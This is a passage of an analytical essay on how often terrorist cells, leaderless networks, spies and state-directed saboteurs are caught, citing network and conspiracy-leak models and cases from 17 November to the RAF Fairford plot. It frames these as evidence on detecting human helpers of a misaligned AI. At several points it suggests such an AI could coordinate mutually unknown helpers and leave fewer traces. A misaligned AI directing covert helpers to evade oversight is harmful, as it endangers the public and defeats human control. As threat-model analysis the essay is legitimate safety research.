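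Prevent already turns most people away. In 2020 only a little over 10 per cent of referrals led to its full programme of support. A test based on ideology is a natural way to cut the numbers and probably excludes many people who pose no danger, but it also excludes people who are fascinated by killing and have no settled reason for it. The first people to help a misaligned AI could be excluded too, because no existing list of extremist ideologies would include theirs.

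The youth of some suspects causes further difficulties. MI5 recently investigated a 13-year-old. A child has had little time to acquire a criminal record, and the main British arrangements for managing dangerous offenders are designed for people already convicted of a serious offence. Younger plotters don't seem to be more careless, either. Ellis and colleagues expected younger perpetrators to leak more, but found no relationship between age and leakage.

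Some attackers also act very soon after preparing. Police1 reports that final preparations often come only days or hours before an attack, and Abedi struck four days after returning to Britain. Knife attacks, now the usual kind of completed jihadist attack in the EU, leave little time for detection, so a service that waits for signs of an actual plot will miss many of these attackers.

A short plot can follow a long history of warnings. The Southport attacker's parents learned of the immediate danger only in the week before the attack, though his school had been worried about him since 2019. The time to intervene with someone like him is before there is a plot to find, when a service's only evidence is behaviour that many harmless people also show.

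## Do small cells and leaderless networks hide better than organised groups?

People who plot together can expose one another, a risk that lone actors avoid. Having fewer contacts limits the damage from any one arrest but makes complicated work harder to organise. If this is right, small cells and leaderless networks should be hard to find but not very effective. The history mostly fits, though two of the worst exceptions killed 245 people in total.

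### Why links are both useful and dangerous

The classic example is the network of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001, which *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (Krebs, 2002) reconstructed from press reports of who had lived, studied or trained with whom. Only 27 of the 171 possible pairs had such a tie, and many men on the same plane were more than two steps apart in the network. Osama bin Laden said on a captured videotape that those who trained to fly did not know the others.

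Krebs calculated an average of 4.75 steps from one hijacker to another, which is a lot for 19 people. Meetings, including one in Las Vegas, added six temporary links and cut the average to 2.79, a drop of 41 per cent. (His averages for each man imply a smaller drop, from about 3.5 to 2.6.) He concluded that covert networks give up efficiency for secrecy, and that they may be most vulnerable to discovery when their members are active.

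The hijackers could work with so little contact because many already trusted one another from school, family or the Afghan camps. Their weak point was the pilots, who had both the rare skills and most of the connections. Arresting a few of them would have damaged the plot most, but the authorities would have had to find them first. Krebs mapped the network after the attack, when the names were known, and he warned that one newly discovered tie could change who looked important.

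Carlo Morselli and colleagues later re-examined Krebs's network. According to a summary in *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster* (2007), they suggested that a group with longer to complete its task adopts a more secure structure. The hijackers had one task and could go quiet for long periods, but drug smugglers can't because they have to keep moving shipments.

*Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) follows a drug-smuggling ring under heavy police pressure. The ring became less centralised, and some of its most important members became less important. Morselli and Petit suggest that this flexibility, which researchers usually treat as a strength, may have made the network's eventual collapse worse under intense policing. One possible reason is that people who reorganise have to make new contacts while the police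 are watching.

Roy Lindelauf, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers expressed the trade-off as a score. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out this type of model, in which a network's score is the product of two numbers:

score = secrecy × information

Information is high when messages pass through few people to reach their recipients. Secrecy is the share of the network that would stay hidden, on average, after the authorities detected one member. If five people are all in touch with one another, information is 1, the maximum, but secrecy is 0 because any one of them can expose the rest. If the five never communicate, detecting one leaves 80 per cent of them hidden, but information is 0. Both groups score zero overall, so people who want to achieve something together have to accept some risk of exposure.

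The best arrangement between those extremes changes with the assumed risk of detection and the measure of information, so the model is a poor guide to what a real group will look like. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) finds a similar trade-off for a leader who designs a network and then hides inside it. The paper compares the leader to the Minotaur, which could not be sealed into the Labyrinth because its victims had to reach it.

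### How long can a group keep a secret?

Numbers matter as well as links. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how quickly a secret comes out as more people hold it. His targets were conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that each person in on a secret has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in a year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. With N people, the probability that the secret has come out after t years is

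L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. For a small group, this is close to N × p, so the secret lasts about 1 ÷ (N × p) years on average, and doubling the number of people halves that time.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic evidence at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out in the time it actually took. The NSA case gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave one 60 times higher. With the lowest value, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure:

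L = 1 − e^(−10 × 0.00513) ≈ 0.05

Grimes's lowest value for p gives a cell of ten an expected life of more than 24,000 years, so it can't be right for terrorists. A better guide is 17 November, a Greek left-wing group that carried out attacks for 26 years before the police arrested a single member. A court convicted 15 people in 2003. If all 15 are treated as members throughout, Grimes's method gives a p of about 1,800 in a million, more than 400 times his lowest value and seven times his highest. At that rate, a group of 15 would last 38 years on average, and a group of 150 just over four.

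Even this higher value implies that three people plotting for nine months would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of giving themselves away. The authorities stop most of the jihadist plots on record, so either ordinary plotters are far more careless than 17 November was, or outsiders discover them, a possibility Grimes's model leaves out.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the fullest case against Grimes's model. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which overstates how often people leak. He also counted all 30,000 NSA employees as conspirators, which has the opposite effect. If only 300 of them knew, the estimated leak rate per person (p) would be a hundred times higher. The three scandals have little in common, and Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed them were not conspirators.

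Hagen also disputes that one leak is enough. In 2006 a technician at the telephone company AT&T described its cooperation with the NSA, but little happened until Edward Snowden leaked documents seven years later. A single leak is probably more dangerous to a terrorist cell, since the police can act on a tip that would never convince a newspaper.

Critics also faulted the mathematics, including in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the equations for groups whose size changes over time but kept the main conclusions. The formula above still treats a yearly probability, which can't exceed 1, as if it were a rate, so no conspiracy in the model can reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in less than three years, even with millions of members. The error is negligible for small groups.

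Ross (2022) points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. This is their most important limit for terrorism, because a cell of three friends fits that description well.

### Leaderless resistance

Leaderless resistance is the extreme form of organising in small cells, because it removes the links between them. Ulius Amoss, a former American intelligence officer, proposed it early in the Cold War as a way to resist communism. Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader from Texas, adapted it for use against the American government. He published his essay on it in a Klan newsletter in 1983 and again in 1992, according to FDD (2010), an American think tank. *Founding Fathers of the Modern American Neo-Nazi Movement* (Lewis and Ingram, 2023) counts him as one of three founders.

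An informant who joins one cell can betray only that cell, which makes the cause resistant to informers and traitors, according to *Leaderless resistance today*. FDD adds that the lack of an organisation makes civil lawsuits and racketeering prosecutions more difficult.

A movement still needs some way to spread its ideas. The Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Terrorism* (2017) describes underground cells that commit the crimes and a public wing that produces propaganda, much of which American law protects as free speech. The police can watch the public wing, but doing so doesn't necessarily lead them to the cells.

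#### The Earth Liberation Front

Environmental and animal rights militants made the most use of leaderless networks. Any cell could claim an attack in the name of the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) or the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) without asking permission. Chermak, Freilich and colleagues (2013), in *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks*, counted 239 arsons and bombings under the two names in the United States between 1995 and 2010. More than 42 per cent caused substantial damage or worse, but none killed anyone.

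The police made at least one arrest in roughly 81 of these cases, or about 34 per cent. Those arrests led to 59 people being convicted of a total of 147 offences, and seven of the 59 committed 65 of those offences. A few chronic offenders may therefore have been behind much of what looked like a national movement, although nobody knows who was responsible for the unsolved two thirds of cases.

Chermak and colleagues think the offenders were hard to identify because few had been active in legal protest and most had met through friends. However, only about 5 per cent of the offenders in the data acted alone, and nearly everyone else had an accomplice who could name them. Almost all pleaded guilty, and the researchers note that these offenders provided leads about how the cells worked and who belonged to them.

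The best-documented cell called itself the Family. The Department of Justice linked it to more than 40 crimes between 1995 and 2001, which caused over $45 million in damage. In 1998 the ELF burned down buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado. The first arrests came only in December 2005, after what the department called a nine-year investigation and about four years after the Family's last attack.

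Investigators made their breakthrough when Jacob Ferguson, a former member, agreed to record conversations with the others for the FBI. Greg Harvey, a detective on the case, told The Intercept's *The Green Scare* (2019) that the police had set out to break the group's refusal to cooperate with the authorities, and had succeeded. Joe Dibee fled and stayed free until Cuban officials detained him in 2018. Another member was still missing then.

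Attacks in the two names fell sharply in 2006 and stayed fairly low until 2010. In *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2026), the political scientist Jesse Humpal finds this consistent with disruption and deterrence. Deterrence probably mattered more, at least for the Family, because its members had already stopped. News of prison sentences can deter even leaderless cells that can't betray one another.

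The campaign lasted about ten years at full strength and achieved little. An Oregon slaughterhouse that Dibee and others burned down in 1997 never reopened, but Vail rebuilt its lodge and completed the expansion the arsonists had wanted to stop. In 2006 Congress increased the penalties for attacks on animal businesses.

#### The American far right and its online successors

Beam's movement has held to the idea for more than forty years, although individual cells and attackers have rarely lasted long. Eric Rudolph was an exception. He bombed the 1996 Atlanta Olympics and then a gay bar and two abortion clinics, killing two people but doing nothing to end abortion. After investigators identified him in 1998, he hid in the Appalachian mountains for five years, until a local policeman on night patrol found him behind a grocery shop.

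The newer networks formed online. Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group founded in 2015, spread the view that attacks could hasten the collapse of society. American authorities have linked its members to several killings. The group broke up in 2020 after a series of arrests. Its founder, Brandon Russell, and an accomplice later planned to black out Baltimore, but they discussed the plan with an FBI informant. A judge sentenced Russell to 20 years in prison in August 2025. The Terrorgram Collective, a set of channels on the messaging service Telegram, lasted about five years before American prosecutors charged two of its alleged leaders in 2024.

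Such networks are less leaderless than Beam's essay recommends, because someone has to run their channels. They also recruit strangers, which gives informants a way to join that a cell of old friends does not. This fits Ross's point about conspiracies that need new members.

The Combating Terrorism Center's article counts one far-right attack or plot against American infrastructure and related businesses in the 2000s, 14 in the 2010s and 31 between 2020 and mid-2025. Part of the increase may come from better records of foiled plots. None of these attacks brought society any closer to collapse. The most disruptive shooting of recent years cut power to about 45,000 customers in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022. Many people suspect the far right, but the police had arrested nobody by March 2026, so the motive is uncertain.

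### Three long survivors

17 November, a Greek group named after the date of a student uprising against the military dictatorship, murdered the CIA's station chief in Athens in December 1975. Over the next quarter of a century it killed American, Turkish and British officials, as well as Greek politicians and businessmen. The group was small, and three of those convicted were brothers. The court also convicted a man of leading it, so it wasn't leaderless.

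The group went 26 years without an arrest, until a bomb went off early in the hands of one of the brothers, Savvas Xiros, in June 2002. He talked to investigators from his hospital bed, the police found the group's safe houses within days, and they had nearly all the suspects by September.

17 November survived for so long partly because policing was weak. American officials had complained for years that Greece was not trying hard enough to catch the group, and the search became more serious only after it murdered the British defence attaché in 2000. The group wanted Greece to leave NATO and the European Union, but Greece remained in both.

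Germany's Revolutionary Cells were much closer to Beam's model, though they began ten years before his essay. From 1973, small groups carried out bombings and arson under the shared name, mostly against property, while their members kept ordinary jobs and homes. But two members of an international wing helped hijack an Air France plane to Entebbe, Uganda, in 1976.

The police got an early lead in 1978, when investigators questioned a member in hospital after a bomb he was handling badly injured him, but the cells survived. They wound down in the early 1990s after disputes over their purpose and over the murder of a former comrade by a Palestinian-linked group. A former member, Tarek Mousli, began giving prosecutors extensive evidence against the others only in 1999, when the organisation had been inactive for years.

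The Unabomber was Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived in a cabin in Montana. He sent or planted bombs from 1978 to 1995, mainly targeting people he associated with modern technology. The FBI's task force grew to more than 150 people without identifying him.

He then demanded that newspapers publish his 35,000-word manifesto, and the Washington Post did so in September 1995. His brother David recognised the ideas and some of the phrasing, and went to the FBI. Agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996, nearly 18 years after his first bomb. He had no accomplices who could betray him, but he was caught because he wanted people to read his ideas. A human helper of a misaligned AI might never publish anything that someone could recognise in this way.

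An accident ended 17 November, quarrels ended the Revolutionary Cells, and a relative's tip ended Kaczynski's campaign. Patient searching of the kind Kaplan models did not end any of them. All three are famous because they lasted so long, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical group survives.

### Why are anarchist attacks in Europe so rarely foiled?

Between 2023 and 2025, the authorities foiled only one of the 65 left-wing and anarchist attacks that Europol recorded, probably largely because there is little to find beforehand. Setting fire to a parked car takes perhaps a day or two of planning and no training or rare materials. In Kaplan's model, the odds of stopping an attack that takes two days to prepare are less than 1 per cent of the odds of stopping one that takes nine months.

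The attackers also tend to be groups of friends in circles that distrust the police. Italy's Informal Anarchist Federation, which appeared in 2003, is a name that separate groups use to claim attacks, much as American militants used the ELF name. There is no membership list to seize, and an informer in one group may know nothing about the others. Police could not hope to guard the targets, because almost any bank branch, police car or telephone mast could be one.

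Whether a cell is caught also depends on police priorities. A force with limited staff will reasonably put more of its informants among people who want to kill. When Italian anarchists shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of a nuclear engineering company, in the leg in May 2012, the police arrested two men within about four months. Evidence to solve a shooting is often easier to get than advance warning of one, but the speed of the arrests also suggests that some cells escape because nobody is looking very hard for them.

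The count may exaggerate the difference. If officers stop three people carrying petrol at night, they may well record an attempted arson or nothing at all, while a similar stop involving a jihadist would probably count as a foiled terrorist attack. The true foil rate could therefore be somewhat higher than one in 65, though it is unlikely to be close to the jihadist rate.

### Do the groups that hide best do the least harm?

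Deaths and time at large suggest a rough trade-off.

| Who | From first attack to capture or break-up | Recorded attacks | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | 26 years | more than 100 | 23 |
| Revolutionary Cells | about 20 years | 186 | 1 in Germany |
| The Unabomber | nearly 18 years | 16 bombs | 3 |
| National Socialist Underground | 12 years | 10 murders, 3 bombings | 10 |
| The Family | about 10 years | more than 40 crimes | 0 |
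| Oklahoma City bombers | 2 days | 1 | 168 |
| Anders Breivik | a few hours | 2 on one day | 77 |

The Red Army Faction was more tightly organised than the Revolutionary Cells and faced the same German police in the same years. Its members lived underground and attacked prominent people. The police caught its founding leaders in 1972, about two years after it began, but new members kept it going until 1998, and it killed more than 30 people. The Revolutionary Cells lost far fewer members to arrest and did far less harm.

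Poor coordination is the best-supported reason for the difference. According to FDD's article, a diffuse movement struggles to achieve major strategic goals. No leaderless network has carried out anything like the attacks of 11 September, which needed trained pilots, money from abroad and four teams acting on the same morning. A misaligned AI might escape this limit, since it could coordinate helpers who didn't know of one another.

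Isolation also makes it harder to learn. Kaczynski was a gifted mathematician, yet he made bombs for seven years before one killed anybody. Accidents injured members of both 17 November and the Revolutionary Cells and led the police to other members. Practice can make up for some of this, and Chermak and colleagues warn that repeat offenders become more effective over time.

The evidence on harm is weaker, because many of these groups did not want to kill. The ELF attacked buildings when it expected them to be empty. The Revolutionary Cells killed one man in Germany, a state minister, and said they had meant only to wound him. A network with the same structure but more willing to kill could have killed many more people. Attackers can also do serious property damage without much skill. In March 2024 a German left-wing group set fire to an electricity pylon and stopped production at Tesla's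 factory near Berlin for about a week.

Movements that go leaderless may already be weak. *Leaderless Resistance and the Truly Leaderless* notes that the academic literature traces the approach to organisational failure. If a movement gives up on leaders because the police have already broken its organisation, it would probably achieve little under any structure. Some of the ineffectiveness that appears to come from secrecy would then be the result of earlier defeats.

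Killing people can also shorten a group's survival, because it brings more investigators. But a small cell can evidently kill repeatedly for years if investigators look in the wrong place. The National Socialist Underground, a German neo-Nazi cell of three, murdered nine men from immigrant families and a policewoman between 2000 and 2007, while the police looked for the killers mainly among the victims' relatives and associates. The cell came to light only in November 2011, when two of the three died after a bank robbery.

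The attacks in Oklahoma City and Norway are harder to reconcile with the theory. Timothy McVeigh, an army veteran, blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995 with the help of Terry Nichols, whom he had met in the army. A state trooper stopped McVeigh about 90 minutes later because his car had no number plate. In Norway, Breivik spent years preparing alone and surrendered to the police on the island where he had shot most of his victims. Both men could carry out their attacks without a large organisation and without staying hidden afterwards.

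Hagen argues that many conspiracies succeed with only temporary secrecy. Someone planning a single attack needs to stay hidden only until the attack, so the years that 17 November survived are irrelevant. McVeigh and Breivik both left traces before their attacks. McVeigh told a friend, Michael Fortier, his plan, and Fortier warned nobody. Norwegian customs passed Breivik's name to the security service, along with many others, over a small purchase of chemicals from Poland, and the service had not followed it up when he attacked.

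## How often are people who secretly serve a foreign state caught?

Spies may be a better guide than terrorists to the human helpers of a misaligned AI. A spy serves a capable outside power, which can do much of the planning. He may already hold a trusted post that gives him lawful access to what the power wants. He need not hurt anybody, and if all goes well for him, nobody ever learns that anything happened. But unlike someone planning a single attack, he has to keep his secret for as long as he is useful, sometimes for decades.

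This removes many of the clues that expose terrorists, such as an attempt to buy a gun. But a spy has to communicate with the state he serves, and often works for an employer that vets its staff.

### How long do known spies last?

The best public figures come from Katherine Herbig, who studied American spies for a US Defense Department centre on personnel security. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) covered 173 people, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) extended the count to 209. Most of the 209 had passed secrets to a foreign government or tried to, but the total also includes cases of leaks to the press, illegal exports and theft of trade secrets.

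| How long they spied | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 (26%) |
| Less than a year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 (18%) |
| One to five years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 (29%) |
| Five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 (27%) |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

The authorities stopped only 26 per cent of these people before they passed anything on. In START's data on American jihadist plots, intervention stopped 74 per cent before any of the planned violence happened. The real gap is probably wider, because a successful spy, unlike a successful attack, appears in the data only if somebody finds him.

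Spies can be arrested long after they stop spying. Robert Lipka, a clerk at the NSA, sold documents to the Soviet Union in the mid-1960s, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1996.

If long spying careers have become rarer, the change seems to have come after the Cold War. Among people who passed something on, the share who lasted five years or more was 40 per cent in the earliest group, 42 per cent in the 1980s and 25 per cent after 1990. Herbig calls the trend heartening, since the share among all spies, including those who passed nothing on, fell from 37 per cent to 26 and then 18 per cent across the same groups. But part of that fall reflects the many young enlisted men who tried to sell secrets in the 1980s and failed.

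Even that later drop is uncertain. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by the end of 2015, and a careful spy who began in 2000 might not be in the data yet. The most recent group also contains more leakers, whose careers tend to be short because publication reveals the leak.

### What gave them away?

Spies run an obvious risk of being caught when they contact the foreign power. Of the 72 people from the 1980s for whom Herbig could establish how they began, 28 first contacted an embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies spies are likely to approach. Undercover agents caught others, including a man named Orr, who sold some of his sensitive data on American military satellites for $5,000 to an FBI agent who he thought represented China.

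Investigators also find spies through other cases. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman in the US Navy, began emailing a jihadist website in London in late 2000. Investigators later raided the home of the site's founder and found a plan showing how Abujihaad's battle group would move. In December 2006 the FBI arrested Abujihaad's former roommate in a sting over a planned attack on a shopping mall. The roommate said Abujihaad had panicked at news of the founder's arrest. Agents arrested Abujihaad in March 2007, about six years after the leak.

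Family members can also expose spies. John Walker, a Navy radioman, spied for the Soviet Union for nearly two decades and ran a small ring that included his son and brother. His former wife had known about his spying for years before she told the FBI in 1984.

The two most damaging cases of the late Cold War took even more work to solve, although both men's employers had professional counterintelligence staff. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. Over the next year or so the CIA lost most of its agents in the Soviet Union, and Moscow executed at least ten of the people he had betrayed, so the CIA knew very early that something was badly wrong. But it considered other explanations, Ames passed two lie-detector tests, and the agency was slow to act when a colleague reported his sudden wealth in 1989. Investigators eventually matched his bank deposits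 to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, nearly nine years after he began spying.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first sold secrets to Moscow in 1979 and continued, with long breaks, until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. His brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, had raised suspicions about him in 1990, but nothing came of it. The FBI later spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's spying. It identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer $7 million for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice.

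In both cases, investigators found it much easier to tell that there was a spy than to work out who it was. The clues that finally identified those spies might not exist for an AI's human helper. Herbig found that 68 per cent of American spies since 1990 received no payment, so most had no unexplained wealth of the kind that exposed Ames. An AI also has no disgruntled officers who could sell its files, so investigators would need some way to read its records themselves.

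### What about the spies nobody found?

Like the British study of convicted extremists, Herbig's figures can't show what share of offenders get caught. They also make the typical spy's career look too short, because careless spies are more likely to be in the data.

Suppose 100 careless spies each have a 50 per cent chance of being caught every year, and 100 careful ones each have a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, the authorities have caught practically all of the careless spies and about 18 of the careful ones. About two thirds of these 118 were caught within two years, which makes detection look faster than it is, because the figure leaves out the 82 spies who are still working.

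Venona, an American project that deciphered Soviet messages mostly from the 1940s, found code names for about 350 people in the United States with covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Researchers have matched fewer than half to real names. Some of the unidentified people may have been little more than talkative acquaintances of a Soviet officer. Still, the results suggest that a government can read part of an adversary's correspondence and fail to identify many of the adversary's helpers.

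Sabotage leaves more to investigate than espionage does, but saboteurs can still be hard to catch. On 30 July 1916, while the United States was still neutral in the First World War, German agents blew up a store of munitions on Black Tom Island in Jersey City. According to *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017), the explosion killed two people and injured hundreds, and the authorities arrested nobody for it.

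### Saboteurs recruited online

Russia used to rely mostly on its own officers for this kind of work. The risk firm Dragonfly found that Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of recorded hostile incidents in Europe before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). After Russia invaded Ukraine, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, and Russia turned to local criminals and people it recruited online.

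The number of incidents has risen, though the counts vary with what they include. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports that a newer count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, rose 16 per cent in the year to September 2026. Dragonfly reported a 62 per cent increase in "hybrid" attacks, a category much broader than sabotage.

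We can't calculate a foil rate from these counts. To blame Russia for a warehouse fire, investigators usually have to find the person who set it or the messages that ordered it. If they find neither, they may record the fire as an accident or insurance fraud, so the total leaves out some of the most successful saboteurs. Better detective work would also raise the total, which may explain some of the recent increase.

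British figures cover the plots that the authorities dealt with. ABC News' *MI5 spy chief says Russia and Iran are behind a 'staggering' rise* reported in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had tackled 20 Iranian-backed plots since 2022. In his October 2026 speech, McCallum, the head of MI5, said that the agency's Iran-linked operations had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain in the previous 12 months. *Iranian 'aggression' in UK targets Jews, says MI5 boss* (Cregor, 2026) reported that he described Iran as using criminal proxies against dissidents, Iranian media organisations and Israeli sites. That spring, arsonists and saboteurs struck synagogues, businesses and ambulances in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. A group with an Islamist name claimed the attacks, but McCallum said that members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards were behind them.

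Fifty arrests could represent far fewer than 50 plots. The suspected plot at RAF Fairford has led to at least eight arrests. If every plot led to eight, 50 arrests would represent about six plots. Some of the arrests may also have followed successful attacks.

MI5's state-threat caseload has quadrupled in ten years, and MI5 chief McCallum said the service now devotes more resources to such threats than it did during the Cold War. The increase could come from more plotting, more searching or both. In Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), McCallum also says that expelling 1,000 officials from Russian embassies reduced Russia's capabilities and forced it to rely on volunteers and criminals. Amateurs are probably easier to catch than trained officers, but there are many more of them to recruit.

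### The suspected plot at RAF Fairford

In the early hours of 27 September 2026, police arrested five British men outside RAF Fairford, a base in south-west England from which American bombers had been striking Iran. The Jewish Chronicle's *RAF Fairford 'plot co-ordinated by handler working on behalf of Iran'* (2026) describes the first court hearing, which gave the fullest account. Prosecutors said a man known as "Ali" had ordered the five to drive vans carrying petrol to the base, park them and walk away. Soon afterwards the men received a message that there was a bomb in the vehicles. One of them called the police, who found petrol but no explosives.

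The public account therefore credits one of the drivers with the discovery. The authorities may have known more than they have disclosed. But prosecutors allege that one of the men filmed the base's perimeter for Ali on 22 August, 36 days earlier, and nobody has said publicly that this led to any action at the time.

It is unclear whether the plot counts as foiled. The police intervened, but only because a participant called them, and START would count a participant's change of mind as a failure by the plotters. The drivers may have known very little. Any who were deceived would not be human helpers in the sense used here. A helper who knew what he was doing from the start might have had no reason to call the police.

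Prosecutors have charged two men under Britain's National Security Act. They accuse Mohmed Abdulkarim of assisting a foreign intelligence service by acting as Ali's intermediary and receiving about £70,000 for it. They accuse Nouman Essghir, one of the five men arrested outside the base, of carrying out the reconnaissance on 22 August. As of 20 November, both were likely to plead not guilty and their trial was due in November 2027, according to Al-Monitor's *Two men to stand trial in UK next year over RAF Fairford* (2026). Six other people were on police bail. Iran's ambassador denies that his country was involved, and no court has yet tested the prosecution's account.

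Nothing exploded, but the United States withdrew its B-1 bombers from Fairford on security grounds shortly after the arrests. If the plot was meant to frighten the Americans into moving the aircraft, rather than to destroy them, it worked. Prosecutors said that Ali might also be connected to an incident at the Israeli embassy earlier in the year, when videos online suggested that a drone had attacked it with a chemical weapon. That connection would fit a campaign meant at least partly to cause alarm.

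### Catching the recruit and reaching the director

Someone who commits sabotage for a foreign state usually works for a director in another country. The police can catch the saboteur after the damage is done, or prevent the damage without catching the director.

A fire in London led to the first of these outcomes. In March 2024, men working for Russia's Wagner Group burned a warehouse in Leyton that held supplies for Ukraine. Police caught them within weeks, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced the organiser, Dylan Earl, to 17 years in prison. The court couldn't reach the people who had instructed him online. In Poland, investigators couldn't arrest the main suspects in an explosion that damaged a railway line in November 2025. The government named two Ukrainian citizens who it said were working for Russia, but both had already crossed into Belarus.

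| Case | Recruit caught? | Act prevented? | Director reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Tom, 1916 | No | No | No |
| Leyton warehouse, 2024 | Yes, after the fire | No | No |
| Polish railway, 2025 | Named, but had fled | No | No |
| RAF Fairford, 2026 | Two charged, no verdict | Yes, though the bombers left | Three alleged directors charged |

Fairford is unusual because prosecutors have at least named people above the recruits. On 10 November the US Justice Department announced charges against three men whom it called Iranian operatives, according to Al-Monitor's *US charges three 'Iranian operatives' over UK airbase plot* (2026). They allegedly helped to plan and direct the incident. One was already in jail. *3 Iranian-backed men indicted in attempted plot on RAF Fairford* (Stassis, 2026) reports allegations that he worked from there and that the three conspired to commit about 20 attacks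 across Europe and the United States.

A director who loses a recruit can look for another. If a foreign state wants ten successful acts of sabotage and the police stop 70 per cent of attempts, the state needs about 33 attempts (10 ÷ 0.3). If the police stop 90 per cent, it needs 100. Even at £70,000 an attempt, the sum allegedly paid in the Fairford case, 100 attempts would cost £7 million, which a state could easily afford.

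The supply of willing people may limit the number of attempts more than money does. Each attempt uses up recruits, and long prison sentences should make new ones harder to find. A director who needs people with rare skills or access would run short sooner than one who needs someone to start a fire. The arithmetic also depends on attempts failing independently, but in practice one arrest may expose several others.

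Catching recruits can also be enough to stop the director from getting what he wants. *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026), an account of the IISS study, concludes that Europe is disrupting individual plots but finds it harder to stop the networks behind them. Even so, the sabotage has not stopped European aid to Ukraine, because the aid travels by many routes from many countries and a few fires can't cut it off. A director who needed only one success, such as obtaining one copy of a secret file, would gain much more from the same number of attempts.

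Governments have some ways to act against a director they can't arrest. After Hanssen's arrest, the United States ordered about 50 Russian diplomats to leave. Britain has used the National Security Act to designate both the Revolutionary Guards and the group that claimed the spring attacks, which makes it easier to prosecute people who work for them. The mass expulsions after 2022 removed much of Russia's professional network in Europe, but the people in Moscow who gave the orders were still in place, and sabotage increased.

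## Is it harder to hide among people who are united against you?

If nearly everybody opposes a cause, its few supporters should have trouble finding shelter, and their neighbours should be quick to report them. McCallum relied on something like this idea in his October 2026 speech. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), he wanted a "team of teams" from across society, and warned that Britain's enemies were trying to turn its communities against one another.

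Britain in the Second World War is probably the best case for the idea that hiding is harder among people who are united against you. Very few people there wanted Germany to win, and the authorities caught or turned nearly every agent Germany sent. But Britain had also closed its borders and broken German codes, and the agents were poorly trained. These factors probably mattered more than the public did.

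### Wartime Britain

Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claimed that MI5 had in effect run Germany's spy network in Britain from the fall of France in 1940 until British armies returned to France in 1944. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that decided what information to feed Germany, and he wrote the book in 1945 as an internal report. Andrew, MI5's official historian, writes in *MI5 in World War II* that MI5 turned 120 German agents into double agents, who pretended to keep working for Germany.

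Outsiders can't normally check a claim like Masterman's, because nobody has a list of the spies who escaped detection. But the Allies examined German intelligence records after the war and, according to the foreword to Masterman's book, found nothing to shake British confidence. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)* is more sceptical and calls British control of the German networks an "article of faith". It quotes the official history, which reported that British radio monitoring had found no uncontrolled agents. Monitoring would have missed an agent who never got his radio to work, but he would also have had trouble sending information to Germany.

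The agents came to light in very different ways. MI5 knew most of them by code names.

| Agent | How he came to light |
|---|---|
| Snow | MI5 traced him through information from an earlier double agent |
| Rainbow | He went to the police after a German friend tried to recruit him |
| Tricycle | He told British officials that German contacts had approached him |
| Summer | The authorities arrested him within hours of his parachute landing |
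| Tate | Summer had told MI5 that he was coming |
| Richter | Two lorry drivers mentioned him to a constable |
| Ter Braak | He was never caught, and killed himself |

Richter's capture is the clearest success for public vigilance. The National Archives' *Extract from the MI5 account of the capture of Karel Richter* describes how the lorry drivers, asking a constable for directions in May 1941, mentioned that a man standing nearby seemed to be a foreigner and wanted to go to hospital. The constable questioned the man. At the police station Richter, who had landed two days earlier, produced a Czech passport, and a search found £551 and 1,400 American dollars. But Masterman says Richter had come to deliver money to Tate, who was already working for MI5, so MI5 would probably have caught him anyway.

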